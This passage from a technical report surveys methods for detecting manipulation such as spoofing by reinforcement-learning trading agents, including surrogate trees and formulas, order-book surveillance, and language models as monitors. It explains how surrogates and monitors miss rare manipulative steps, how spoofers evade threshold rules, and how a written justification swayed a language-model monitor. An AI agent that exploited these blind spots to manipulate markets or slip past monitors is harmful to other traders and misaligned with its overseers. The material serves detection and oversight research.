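In practice, the bound serves as a guide to training. The EXPLAIN algorithm adjusts the surrogate's weights to increase its advantage and reduce its distance from the original policy. It needs the estimated value of every action in the recorded states, but it can reuse one fixed set of records, whereas DAGGER and VIPER have to keep querying the policy. However, EXPLAIN replaces the largest difference in the bound with the average squared difference over the recorded states. A state that makes up 0.5% of the records therefore has only 0.5% of the influence on this term, whereas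 the bound uses the largest difference however rare the state is.

Dispoto and colleagues compared EXPLAIN with plain imitation on two standard control tasks. In the first, the agent had to balance a pole using 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. EXPLAIN earned a higher average reward with less variation across six runs, because it used the advantage of each action to tell which differences between actions mattered. In the second, the agent had 50 possible actions for driving a car out of a valley, and plain imitation was good enough.

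They then applied the method to a trading agent that had learned from order-book data. At each step the agent could hold one unit of an asset, hold nothing, or sell one unit short, which profits from a falling price. Its reward was the next price change multiplied by its position, with no trading costs. A ranking of the agent's inputs had given most of them some importance, but the surrogate's weights showed that the agent followed a much simpler rule based on the sign of the volume imbalance. It bought when more volume was waiting at the best bid than at the best ask, and sold short when the reverse was true.

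The authors considered the surrogate's profit close enough to the agent's to be satisfactory. They say their method can outperform plain imitation on trading, but they report that comparison only for the control tasks.

This agent could not have learned to manipulate, because its reward came from recorded prices, which it could not affect. The surrogate did reveal a weakness, since a spoofer can mislead a trader who follows the sign of the imbalance.

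A linear surrogate can also miss a manipulative order entirely. If it assigns the same action to two states, it must assign that action to every state on a straight line between them. For example, an agent with shares might place an ordinary sell order when the imbalance is −0.8 or 0.8, but a large buy order when it is 0, because the large order is too small to tilt a very sell-heavy book and a buy-heavy book is already tilted the way the agent wants. A linear surrogate that copies both sell orders must also sell at 0. More training data would not fix this, but a decision tree could represent the policy with two splits on imbalance.

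### Short formulas

Symbolic regression searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits the data. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, used it on agents that hedge a call option, a contract that gains value when the S&P 500 index rises. The agents reduce the risk by selling some of the index short. Zernikov trained a separate agent for each test year from 2015 to 2023 and fitted formulas to the difference between its hedge and the one given by the standard Black-Scholes model. From the formulas with nearly the lowest error on the previous year's data, he chose the simplest. The result for 2016 was

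hedge = Black-Scholes hedge + σ(eᵐ − 2.949)

with the total limited to between 0 and 1. Here σ is the volatility implied by the option's price, and m compares the index's forward price with the price at which the option holder can buy. For m = 1 and σ = 0.20, the agent hedges with about 0.046 units less of the index than the standard model recommends. This fits a known pattern, in which volatility tends to rise when the index falls and cushions the option's loss.

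The formulas matched the agents closely, with an average correlation of 0.995 between their hedges on test data. But even a small average difference in actions can go with a noticeable difference in results, in either direction. The average error was smallest in 2022, at 0.012, with a correlation of 0.999, yet that was the year in which the formula earned significantly less reward than the agent. In four other years, the formula did significantly better than the agent.

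The formulas leave out the agent's current holding, although the neural network receives it as one of four inputs. This omission probably matters little for a hedge without trading costs, but it would be serious for a market maker, because whether a large buy order goes against the agent's aim depends on its inventory.

### Why a ranking of inputs is not a rule

Researchers using SHAP and other feature attribution methods usually rank the inputs by the average size of their contributions over many states. This ranking does not show what the policy does.

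Suppose an agent trades one share at a time and its inventory is equally often 1 and −1. An honest policy sells when inventory is 1 and buys when it is −1. A second policy does the opposite, always trading against its aim. Both policies have an average output of zero, so SHAP gives inventory a contribution of size 1 in every state for both, and the two rankings are identical. The signs of the contributions in individual states would distinguish the policies, but each describes only one order, not the one that follows.

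In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, the "manipulator" earned a bonus for frequent trading, and its three most influential inputs were short-term volatility, the time of day and its current position. An honest market maker could easily depend on the same three, since it has to watch its inventory and adjust to volatility.

Attribution methods can also disagree about the same agent. Portelli (2026), in *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, applied four methods to four agents that traded the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index, and measured how similarly the methods ranked the inputs shared by their top 20 lists. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, SHAP and the closely related GradientSHAP scored 0.71 for one agent but only 0.09 for another.

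Portelli also tested the SHAP rankings by hiding inputs from a model that predicted the agents' actions. Hiding the highest-ranked inputs should reduce accuracy more than hiding random ones. This was clearly true for one agent and barely true for a second. For the other two, hiding random inputs reduced accuracy more.

### Explanations of trading agents

Portelli also fitted small decision trees to his four agents, which are named after their training methods. He averaged each agent's trades across all 30 shares and labelled each day as buy, hold or sell. The table compares the trees' fidelity over 251 trading days with the share of days on which each agent chose its most common label:

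| Agent | Leaves | Fidelity | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 14 | 48.6% | 33.9% |
| PPO | 12 | 56.2% | 35.5% |
| DDPG | 13 | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| TD3 | 15 | 57.0% | 45.4% |

The trees are readable and capture some of the agents' behaviour, but they are wrong on more than 40% of days. For TD3, the tree is only about 12 percentage points better than always guessing "sell". The averaging also hides trades in individual shares, so an agent that bought one share heavily while selling several others could be labelled "hold". Manipulation of a single share would therefore be hard to see even if the tree predicted every label correctly.

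Portelli's figures raise doubts about his claim that the trees and the SHAP rankings support each other. SHAP placed Bollinger bands, which mark a price range around a moving average, among the most influential inputs for every agent. In the trees, five other indicators account for all the importance, so Bollinger bands have none. An inspector using the trees would therefore describe the same agents differently from one using SHAP.

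In a second experiment, language models turned such results into written explanations. The 12 participants rated the combination of charts and text as clear and moderately trustworthy. These ratings measure only the participants' impressions, and a clear explanation of an inaccurate tree may give an inspector unjustified confidence.

None of the agents in these studies had an incentive to manipulate the market, because their trades could not affect the prices they received. No published study seems to have fitted a surrogate to an agent that had learned to manipulate and then checked whether the surrogate revealed the manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent, which profited from its own price impact, would be a suitable test case. It had only three inputs, so a small tree might be enough to describe its policy.

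### How a surrogate with high fidelity can miss every manipulation

Suppose an inspector records 200,000 steps and the agent places a manipulative order in 0.5% of them, or 1,000 steps. A surrogate with 99.5% fidelity also makes 1,000 errors. The effect depends on where they fall:

| Distribution of errors | Errors in 199,000 ordinary steps | Errors in 1,000 manipulative steps | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
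| Spread evenly | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Concentrated in manipulative steps | 0 | 1,000 | 99.5% |

The second surrogate copies every ordinary order and none of the manipulative ones. If the agent made one decision a second, it would place 117 manipulative orders in a trading day, and inspecting the surrogate would reveal no manipulation.

If a share *m* of all steps is manipulative and the surrogate's fidelity is F, the surrogate can miss up to (1 − F)/*m* of the manipulative steps. To be sure of catching at least 90% of them when *m* is 0.5%, the inspector would need a fidelity of 99.95%. Portelli's trees have error rates between 42% and 51%, more than 80 times the share of manipulative steps in this example.

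A readable tree has only a few splits, so its errors are likely to concentrate in rare states. If one more split could correct either 2% or 0.5% of all steps, a fitting program that maximizes overall fidelity will add the split that corrects 2%. Simplifying the tree afterwards can make the errors in rare states worse. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of fitted trees and merges what has become redundant. If an inspector prunes a tree according to its average performance, the branches for rare states are likely to be among the first removed.

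The DAGGER loop has another weakness when used to detect manipulation, because only the first round records the original policy's own behavior. In the Pong experiment, that round supplied 10 of the 800 games. In later rounds, the surrogate trades, and if it has not learned to place the large false order, it rarely reaches the tilted book that the order would have created. The data then contain few examples of the second half of the sequence. An inspector can avoid this by adding new runs of the original policy in every round.

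### Making rare behaviour visible

VIPER's weighting helps when a wrong action in a manipulative state would greatly reduce the agent's return. If these states make up 0.5% of the data and are weighted five times as heavily as ordinary ones, their share of the training examples rises to about 2.5%. If they are weighted only a fifth as heavily, their share falls to 0.1%. Their weight can be this low when manipulation earns only slightly more than honest trading and no available action would greatly reduce the return.

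The weight measures the reward the agent would lose, which is unrelated to whether the order is lawful. In the model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, spoofing was often exactly as good as an honest action. A surrogate chosen for its reward could replace all of those spoofing actions with honest ones and perform just as well.

An inspector can instead choose the weights to suit the search, for example by giving every large order against the agent's inventory a weight of 50. Such orders would make up about 20% of the training examples, up from 0.5%. The inspector has to decide beforehand what to look for, so this does not help with an unfamiliar kind of manipulation.

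The surrogate's errors are also worth examining, because any manipulative step it misses is a disagreement with the original policy. In the example above, the inspector could list all 1,000 disagreements and look at what the original policy did in each. Every order on the list would be manipulative, so the concentrated errors that make the surrogate misleading would be easy to recognise. This works only for states in the sample, so the sample should include the rare conditions that favour manipulation.

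Manipulation takes several steps, so a surrogate's fidelity on single steps can overstate how well it reproduces manipulation. If errors were independent, a surrogate with 99.5% fidelity would copy only about 90% of 20-action sequences without a mistake. An inspector should score manipulative sequences separately, because a surrogate could score well overall and still fail on every manipulative sequence. For example, the inspector could collect 300 manipulative sequences from the original policy and restart the surrogate from the beginning of each. If the surrogate reproduces all 300, the inspector can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such sequences. This only works if the original policy produces manipulative sequences during the test.

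By then the inspector already knows that the agent manipulates the market, but the surrogate can still show under which conditions it does so. A state machine may work better here than a tree, because its nodes represent phases of behaviour, such as tilting the order book or selling, and its connections represent the conditions under which the agent moves from one phase to the next.

Another check is to compare the surrogate's profits with the agent's in the test market. Byrd's fixed spoofing policy earned far more than his honest one, so a surrogate that left out the spoofing would earn much less than the agent it imitates. Zernikov's formulas show that a performance gap can also have an innocent cause, so a gap is a reason to look further but is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

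Researchers have tested value-based weighting on games and control tasks. The other measures are proposals, and none seems to have been tried on a manipulative trading agent.

### Manipulation that only the surrogate commits

A surrogate can also show a manipulative rule that the original policy does not follow. Suppose a tree has a leaf for states in which the book is neutral and the agent holds fewer than 2 shares, and that this leaf contains 1,000 recorded states. In 900 of them the agent owes shares and places a large buy order, which serves its aim. In the other 100 it holds one share and places an ordinary sell order. The leaf can assign only one action, so it assigns the more common one, the large buy order, to all 1,000 states. If another leaf correctly shows that the agent sells in a buy-heavy book, the two leaves together describe a manipulative sequence for an agent with one share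 that the original policy never carries out.

Giving suspicious orders extra weight makes such mistakes more common. If a leaf contains 10 large orders and 90 ordinary ones, a weight of 50 on the large orders makes the weighted count 500 to 90. The tree then predicts a large order in all 100 states, including the 90 where the policy placed an ordinary one.

Bastani and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a 31-node tree fitted to a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both the tree and the network played perfectly in tests. They then formally checked every possible starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree missed the ball. The network did not fail from that position, but they could not rule out that it failed from others. A proof that a surrogate has a fault, or has none, therefore does not carry over to the original policy.

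The remedy is to check every flagged rule against the original policy by sampling states that satisfy the rule's conditions and querying the policy in each. In the first example, about 100 queries with one share and a neutral book would return only sell orders, so the inspector could drop the flag. This check protects a firm from a false accusation, but it cannot find manipulation that the surrogate left out.

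The original policy also has to supply the actions that come after the flagged one. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The study trained 50 agents in a simulated market with trading costs and compared them with a near-optimal reference policy. The comparison flagged 49 agents for often failing to trade when they should have, but only 38 when it was limited to information the agents could see.

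They then changed a single action to the recommended trade and let the agent's own policy continue from there. In the flagged agents, 99.3% of the supposedly missed gain came from cases where the recommended trade was worse than doing nothing, because the agent's later actions did not follow it up. Yet replacing the whole policy with a rule derived from the reference improved all 50 agents.

A large buy order is part of a manipulative sequence only if the agent later sells. If the surrogate chooses the second order, the inspector may see a combination that the agent would never produce. A reliable check uses the surrogate only to flag a state worth testing, then starts the test market in that state and lets the original policy place both orders.

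## Surveillance from the record of orders and trades

A supervisor without access to a trading agent's policy can still look for manipulation in the record of its orders, cancellations and trades. This is called order-book surveillance. Its methods range from simple rules about order size to models that infer what a trader is trying to achieve.

### What the record contains

An exchange generates a message each time someone places, changes or cancels an order, and each time a trade takes place. Anyone with the full series of messages can rebuild the order book as it stood at any moment. One manipulative episode may take up only a handful of these messages. Verhulst (2024), in *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context*, counted about 9.4 billion of them for crude oil futures (contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date) at the American exchange operator CME Group between July 2019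 and June 2020.

Records differ in how much they reveal about the traders:

| Record | Contents | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Price-level data | Total volume waiting at each price | Individual orders |
| Order-level data | Every order, change, cancellation and trade | The traders' identities |
| Data with broker identities | The broker that sent each order | The broker's client |
| Data with account identities | The account behind each order | Links between accounts, and orders on other exchanges |

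The spoofer who wanted to sell 5 shares placed a false order to buy 40. In price-level data, the volume at the best bid rises from 3 shares to 43 and later falls back to 3. Order-level data show that a single order caused both changes, but only data with account identities show that the order's owner sold 5 shares in between.

Public data usually stop at the first or second row of the table. Even a supervisor's data can have gaps, because one firm may trade under several identifiers. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* that a central clearing house mainly sees which broker sent an order, and that each broker mixes the orders of many clients. They add that a spoofer can divide its orders among several brokers and exchanges.

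### Threshold rules

The simplest detectors apply fixed limits to an order's features. For example, a rule might flag an order that meets all four of these conditions:

- It is at least twice the average size.
- It waits at least one price step behind the best price.
- Its owner trades on the other side of the book while it waits.
- Its owner cancels it within 5 seconds of that trade.

Checking the last two conditions requires account identities. Without them, a rule applied to order-level data can check only whether somebody traded on the other side, which is nearly always true in a busy market.

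An analyst can explain every alarm from such a rule, but a spoofer can evade the rule by splitting the false order into small ones or waiting 6 seconds before cancelling. Looser limits would catch these variations but would also flag more innocent orders. Verhulst gives the example of fast market makers that place orders on several exchanges and cancel the rest as soon as one fills.

Lee, Eom and Park (2013) applied rules of this type to the Korean stock exchange. Until 2002, the exchange displayed the total volume on each side of the order book and the volume at the five best prices, so a large order far from the best price could inflate the displayed total with little risk of being filled. That year, the exchange stopped publishing the totals and showed the ten best prices instead. According to Tao and colleagues' summary, the study found that spoofing was profitable and that spoofers preferred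 volatile, low-priced shares in smaller and less transparent companies.

Verhulst turned the conditions that the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had used in spoofing enforcement cases into a rule with measurable criteria, and searched six agricultural futures markets at CME Group for orders that met them. The number of matching orders ranged from 4,080 for live cattle to 104,200 for soybeans.

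Trading after these orders was generally more expensive in the markets for corn, soybeans, soybean meal and soybean oil, but cheaper in those for wheat and live cattle. The markets may respond differently to false orders. In an earlier analysis of nine episodes from the CFTC's case against JPMorgan, Verhulst and her co-authors found that false orders sometimes attracted more trading interest rather than moving the price. The mixed results could also mean that many of the matching orders were genuine.

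### The shortage of reliable labels

Ruling out either explanation requires knowing which of the flagged orders were false. Researchers need the same information, as labelled examples, to train a classifier or measure its errors. The four main sources of labels all have serious weaknesses.

Prosecuted cases come closest to ground truth. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, cite a 2023 study by Do and Putniņš as an example of work based on such cases. Verhulst collected 204 American spoofing cases from the CFTC, CME Group and the exchange operator ICE. Some include detailed examples of the trading, but no central public dataset lists all known cases with exact times.

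A classifier trained on prosecuted cases learns to find the kinds of manipulation that investigators already knew how to find. The innocent labels are also unreliable, because an order that nobody prosecuted may still have been manipulative. Suppose a dataset contains 100 prosecuted episodes of manipulation and another 100 that nobody discovered, which are labeled innocent. A perfect detector would flag all 200, but its precision measured against the labels would be only 50%.

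Experts can label episodes by hand, but they disagree. In the CFTC's case against the Bank of Nova Scotia, two of the bank's compliance officers had reviewed the same trading. One considered the spoofing "pretty obvious". The other thought the trader was adjusting his exposure to the market, partly because the orders were for single contracts.

A labelling program can produce as many examples as a researcher needs, but a classifier trained on them learns to imitate the program. Labels from a simulation, like those used to train Byrd's recogniser, are accurate but cover only the manipulation that the designers built into the simulation.

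### Classifiers and sequence models

A classifier combines many features and learns from examples how much weight to give each. Tao and colleagues list earlier studies that used several types. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case according to the most similar known cases. A one-class support vector machine learns the boundary of normal trading and flags whatever falls outside it. It needs no examples of manipulation, which helps because labels are scarce. But unusual trading can be innocent, and manipulation may look normal in a market where it is common.

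Other models use the sequence of events. A hidden Markov model treats trading as a series of unobserved phases, such as building up false orders and then removing them, and infers the phases from the visible events.

Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, used a neural network for sequences. They collected order-book data for five securities on five American exchanges, with prices and volumes at up to 30 levels on each side. Each state of the book therefore contains 120 numbers, and the network received ten states at a time. Each layer combines a state with an earlier one, and the gap between them doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4 and so on), so a few layers can connect the beginning of a sequence with its end.

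A program labelled the training sequences as buy-side spoofing, sell-side spoofing or neutral, and a slightly different program labelled the test sequences. The results include the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The representation is the list of numbers the network uses to summarise a sequence.

| Labels in the test | Size of representation | Accuracy | F1 |
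|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-side and sell-side spoofing | 256 | 91.0% | 80.4% |
| Buy-side and sell-side spoofing | 1,024 | 90.2% | 56.9% |
| Both kinds of spoofing, and neutral | 256 | 86.0% | 46.1% |
| Both kinds of spoofing, and neutral | 1,024 | 84.4% | 45.9% |

The paper emphasises an accuracy of 91%, but that test contained no neutral sequences, so the network only had to decide which side of the book the spoofing was on. In the test with neutral sequences, which is closer to surveillance, the F1 score was only 46%.

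High accuracy with a low F1 score usually means that one label is much more common than the others. If 86% of the sequences were neutral, a program that labeled every sequence neutral would reach 86% accuracy without finding any spoofing. The paper gives neither the proportions of the labels nor a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much better the network was than such a program.

The network's input also contains no account identities, so the network can detect an order book that looks spoofed, but not whether the owner of the large order traded on the other side.

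Kularatnam and Stathaki intend the network as a first filter. Experts would label the sequences it flags, and the system would then rank new alarms by how closely their representations resemble those of the confirmed cases. This would use the experts' time efficiently, but Kularatnam and Stathaki have not tested it with experts. Because the experts would see only flagged sequences, they could not correct the network when it misses spoofing.

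### Language models as monitors

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can judge trading records without being trained for the task. A program generated 225 scenarios with five kinds of manipulation: wash trading, spoofing, pump-and-dump, marking the close and churning (repeated buying and selling). The program marked 900 records, half of them manipulative. The models saw each marked record with up to four records on either side, including account names, prices, quantities and cancellations.

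The researchers compared four language models with a set of fixed rules and with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. The classifier learned from 900 other labelled records made by the same program. The figures are averages over 45 combinations of manipulation type, difficulty and market rules, so the F1 scores cannot be calculated exactly from the average precision and recall.

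| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The best language models only matched the fixed rules. Kimi K3 found the most manipulation, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly six in ten innocent records. The implied rate is about one in four for Claude Fable and about one in ten for logistic regression.

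All four models detected spoofing fairly well, with F1 scores between 75% and 84%. On pump-and-dump, three of them scored below 46%, while Kimi K3 reached 71%. A pump-and-dump usually extends over many trades, so a window of nine records may contain too little of it for the models to detect it.

These scores come from tests with neutral account names. When the names hinted at the traders' roles, the models scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher. Real account numbers contain no such hints, so a test that includes them overstates how well a monitor would perform.

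The classifier's advantage is also partly artificial. It scored 100% on spoofing, but the program that generated both its training examples and the test cases always represented spoofing as large cancelled orders. Real spoofers vary more, and innocent traders may cancel large orders too. Still, the comparison shows that the visible records contained enough information to do much better than the language models did.

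Luo and colleagues also tested how a trader's written justification affects monitoring models, which is relevant to firms that explain their own trades. The models had to decide whether an order broke trading rules, such as a limit on borrowing. Claude Fable accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the justification. Instructing it to check the order step by step reduced this to 2. The justification had no clear effect on the other three models.

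### How far an order could move the price

A detector can work without labels by testing whether a false order would have been profitable. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a trader who wants to buy two shares when the cheapest sell orders are at 10 and 11. Buying immediately costs 21. If the trader waits, both prices are equally likely to fall or rise by 1, so the two shares will cost either 19 or 23, an average of 21.

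The trader could instead place a false sell order while waiting. Suppose this reduces the chance of a rise from 50% to 30%. The average cost falls to 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 23 = 20.2. If the false order fills, the trader has to buy back the share at a loss of 1. A 10% chance of a fill therefore adds 0.1 to the average cost, bringing it to 20.3, which is still 0.7 less than buying honestly. In general, the false order saves money if it reduces the chance of a rise by more than a quarter of the chance that it fills.

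Because the ordinary volume imbalance ignores false orders behind the best price, Tao and colleagues use a weighted version that includes several price levels:

I = Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ(bₖ + aₖ)

Here bₖ and aₖ are the volumes at the *k*-th best buying and selling prices, and wₖ is the weight of that level. The result is between 0 and 1, and a balanced book gives 0.5. In the small order book at the start of the report, the three best buying prices have 3, 11 and 18 shares and the three best selling prices have 8, 20 and 15. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the imbalance is 8.4/21.4, or 0.39. A false order to buy 40 shares at the second-best price raises it to 20.4/33.4, or 0.61, even though the orders at the best prices have not changed.

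The method detects spoofing orders by comparing the imbalance just before a market order with the imbalance just after it. If false orders caused the earlier imbalance, it should return towards normal when the spoofer cancels them. The model predicts the imbalance expected under spoofing, and the detector measures whether the observed values are closer to this prediction or to the usual pattern. This requires only price-level data. However, market makers also cancel orders after a trade, which can produce a similar change.

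Fabre and Challet criticise this approach for ignoring the recent flow of orders and for assuming that spoofers always place their orders optimally. Their own detector uses order-level data for bitcoin and ether on the Coinbase exchange to predict how each new order will affect the price over the next second.

The detector's inputs summarise recent orders. Each past limit order counts for

v × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηδ)

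where *v* is its size in dollars, *t* the time since it arrived and δ its distance from the midpoint in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The parameters β and η determine how quickly an order loses importance with time and distance. For example, an order for $50,000 that arrived 0.1 seconds ago at a distance of 5 basis points counts as about $11,200 if β = 10 and η = 0.1, but as only $124 if η = 1. The network receives sums for three values of β and four of η, so it can learn from the data how much distance matters. Together with similar sums for market orders and the bid-ask spread, it has 31 inputs.

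Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units on one million orders to predict a probability distribution for the next price change, and used another million to check its predictions. They then gave it hypothetical orders of different sizes and at different distances from the best price. Orders of at least $50,000 within a few basis points of the best price had the largest predicted effect, with buy orders pushing the price up and sell orders pushing it down. Large bitcoin orders also affected the predicted price of ether, more clearly than large ether orders affected that of bitcoin.

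These are effects on the network's predictions, which rest on correlations. A large buy order may come before a price rise because the trader who placed it reacted to good news slightly earlier than others. The same order placed without the news might raise the price less.

### Almost a third of large orders

To decide whether an order is suspicious, Fabre and Challet imagine that its owner also wants to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best ask. The expected gain from the order is

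ΔC = E[cost without the order] − E[cost with the order]

The large buy order makes the small sale more likely to fill within a second, which saves the trader the spread and the 5-basis-point fee on a market order. If the large order fills, the trader has to sell the bitcoin it bought and pay the fee on the whole amount. The detector flags an order of at least $4,500 if ΔC is positive.

Over four days it examined about 88.3 million orders, of which 8.6 million were large. It flagged about 31% of the large ones, or nearly eight per second. When it also counted smaller orders with a positive expected gain, it flagged about 7% of all orders.

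| Average for large orders | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $25,291 | $15,980 |
| Distance from the best price, in basis points | 7.45 | 4.06 |
| Price change in the expected direction after one second, in basis points | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The paper presents these differences as a validation of the method, but the first two largely follow from how the method works. The detector looks for orders with a large predicted effect and little chance of filling, so it selects large orders away from the best price. For the same reason, its failure to flag any large order at the best price is weak evidence against Cartea and colleagues' model, in which the false order is placed at that price.

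The larger price change is better evidence, since it shows that the network's predictions contain some real information. But the difference of 0.1 basis points is small, equal to one dollar on a price of $100,000.

This condition is strict for the average flagged order. Ignoring the spread, a fill saves 5 cents on the $100 sale, so a large order that raises the chance of that fill by 10 percentage points saves half a cent on average. If the large order itself fills, reselling the $25,291 of bitcoin costs about $12.65 in fees. The large order is therefore profitable only if its chance of filling is below about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

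The detector would flag more orders if it assumed that the owner wanted to sell $1,000 instead of $100, because the benefit would be ten times as large and the cost of an accidental fill would stay the same. Fabre and Challet had no account identities, so they could not check whether the owner of a flagged order was selling anything. The detector also doesn't require the owner to cancel the order, so an investor who hopes to buy bitcoin slightly below the current price could trigger an alarm with a genuine order.

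The 31% is therefore the share of large orders that could have helped a spoofer, not the share that were false. The data had no labels, so the study couldn't measure accuracy or a false-alarm rate. Flagged orders often arrived in quick succession with similar round sizes, which suggests that one trader sent them. Trades also followed on the other side. With account identities, a supervisor could check whether the same trader placed the orders and made the trades.

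The paper dates the training data to 1–3 December 2022 and the flagged orders to 4–7 December 2024, but it describes the data as a single week in 2022. One of the years is probably a misprint. If not, the detector relied on patterns two years old.

The method takes less than 100 microseconds per order, which is fast enough for live use. It is probably most useful for narrowing a search. A large cancelled order that could not have moved the price is a poor candidate for spoofing, so the method could remove some of the false alarms that threshold rules produce.

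### Inferring a reward from orders

An observer who can link orders to a trader can study the trader's whole strategy instead of single orders. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring the reward a trader pursues, looking for one that would make the trader's observed actions optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding a policy for a given reward.

The observer first divides the market into states, then records which action the trader takes in each. If the observed action in state *s* is a*, a candidate reward R has to satisfy

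Q_R(s, a*) ≥ Q_R(s, a)

for every other action *a*, where Q_R is the value of an action under that reward. A common method chooses the reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by the widest total margin. It keeps the rewards within fixed limits, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin.

In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (2012), Yang, Paddrik and colleagues used this approach in a simulated market for E-Mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index. They distinguished high-frequency traders from others with more than 90% accuracy. Verhulst's summary gives at least 92% accuracy in identifying high-frequency spoofing strategies. The labels came from the simulation, so these figures measure how well the method separates strategies that the researchers had programmed.

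Distinguishing fast traders from slow ones is useful for understanding a market, but high-frequency trading is legal, and a method that identifies it may not detect manipulation. The spoofing result is more relevant, although a spoofer that learned its own routine might be harder to recognise than a programmed one.

A later study, *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015), used real E-Mini data that let the researchers follow individual participants' actions. It used the inferred rewards as features for a classifier. Traders with similar rewards ended up in the same group, even if they traded different amounts.

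Yang and colleagues compared two ways of inferring the reward. One represents it as a weighted sum of features of the state. The other allows more complicated rewards by starting with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and updating it with each observed action. They also tested a classifier based on summary statistics, such as trading volume and inventory. They report that the inferred rewards could be used to classify traders accurately and sort them into meaningful groups. They argue that these rewards are more informative than the summary statistics because they reflect what traders want under different market conditions.

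### Why several rewards fit the same orders

The inverse problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which actions are best. Rewards with different meanings can also lead to exactly the same orders, which is a bigger problem for surveillance.

Suppose a trader owns one share in a neutral book. It can place an ordinary sell order, which earns an average of 0.25 cents, or place a large buy order to tilt the book and then sell for 0.50 cents. For simplicity, there is no discounting and the large order never fills. The trader tilts the book and sells. These two rewards both explain its behaviour:

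| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sell order in the neutral book | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Large buy order that tilts the book | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Sell order in the tilted book | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total for tilting the book and selling | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reward A is profit alone. Reward B seems to describe a trader who values a misleading order book for its own sake. But if B also deducts 0.20 whenever the book returns to neutral before the sale, the two rewards lead to the same best actions in any market, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

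In other cases, more data help. The two market makers in the fill-preference test placed the same orders despite their different inventory aversions, but they might act differently in other states, such as when they hold more shares. An observer who saw them do so could rule out one of the two aversion values.

The ambiguity matters less when the inferred rewards serve only to classify traders. If the method always chooses among the possible rewards in the same way, similar traders will still get similar results. The ambiguity matters more if a supervisor wants to use the inferred reward as evidence of a motive.

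Inferred rewards may also fail to separate honest learning agents from manipulative ones, because both may have been trained to maximise profit. In Byrd's experiments, the restricted agent and the unconstrained agent received the same reward, but only the unconstrained one learned to spoof. Perfect inference would recover the same reward for both. In practice, an observer who simplifies the states and actions may infer different rewards, but the difference then reflects the agents' conduct rather than their goals.

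The method also assumes that the trader acts at least nearly optimally. An agent that stopped learning early may repeat mistakes that lose money, and the method will then infer a reward that favors those mistakes.

### Comparing a trader with a fraudulent agent

A supervisor can compare a trader's actions with those of a known manipulator instead of inferring the trader's goals. In *Using a Model of Fraudulent Trader for Fraud Detection*, Fratrič, Klous and van Engers built a simulated agent that carries out a pump-and-dump, then measured how closely a monitored trader's actions matched the agent's.

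Their market has two exchanges, one of which is less liquid, so purchases there raise the price more. The fraudulent agent buys on the less liquid exchange until day 55. It then sells in small portions on the more liquid one, where its sales lower the price less. The other traders either buy and sell at random or follow the trend, buying when the price is above its seven-day average. The researchers based the design on suspected manipulation of the bitcoin price in 2017 and 2018.

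For each recorded market state, the method calculates what the fraudulent agent would have done and compares it with what the monitored trader did. The score for one action is

m = 0.4 × (same order type) + 0.4 × (same exchange) + 0.2 × e^(−d²)

The first two terms in brackets are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the difference between the two amounts. If the agent buys, a trader who buys 0.5 units more on the same exchange scores 0.96, and one who sells the same amount as the agent there scores 0.60. The similarity between the trader and the agent is the average score over all recorded actions.

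The supervisor doesn't know when a real manipulator would start selling or how much it would trade. The method therefore tries many values for these parameters, simulates the agent's actions with each and keeps the values that give a high similarity. In the test, the method identified the day on which selling began but not the parameters for the amounts, because the typical purchase was only about 0.2 units. Amounts that small differ so little that almost any two get close to the maximum similarity.

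The similarity was much higher for the fraudulent agent than for the random and trend-following traders. Fratrič and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.89, slightly above the score of a trader who keeps buying on the less liquid exchange, which costs more than necessary but is not illegal. On day 54, the monitored trader had a little less than a 50% chance of being fraudulent by this measure. On day 55, when it started selling, its score passed the threshold.

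The alarm therefore came only after the agent had pushed the price up. An earlier alarm might have flagged someone who was merely buying where prices were high. A supervisor could still limit the damage by stopping the remaining sales, which the agent spreads over many steps.

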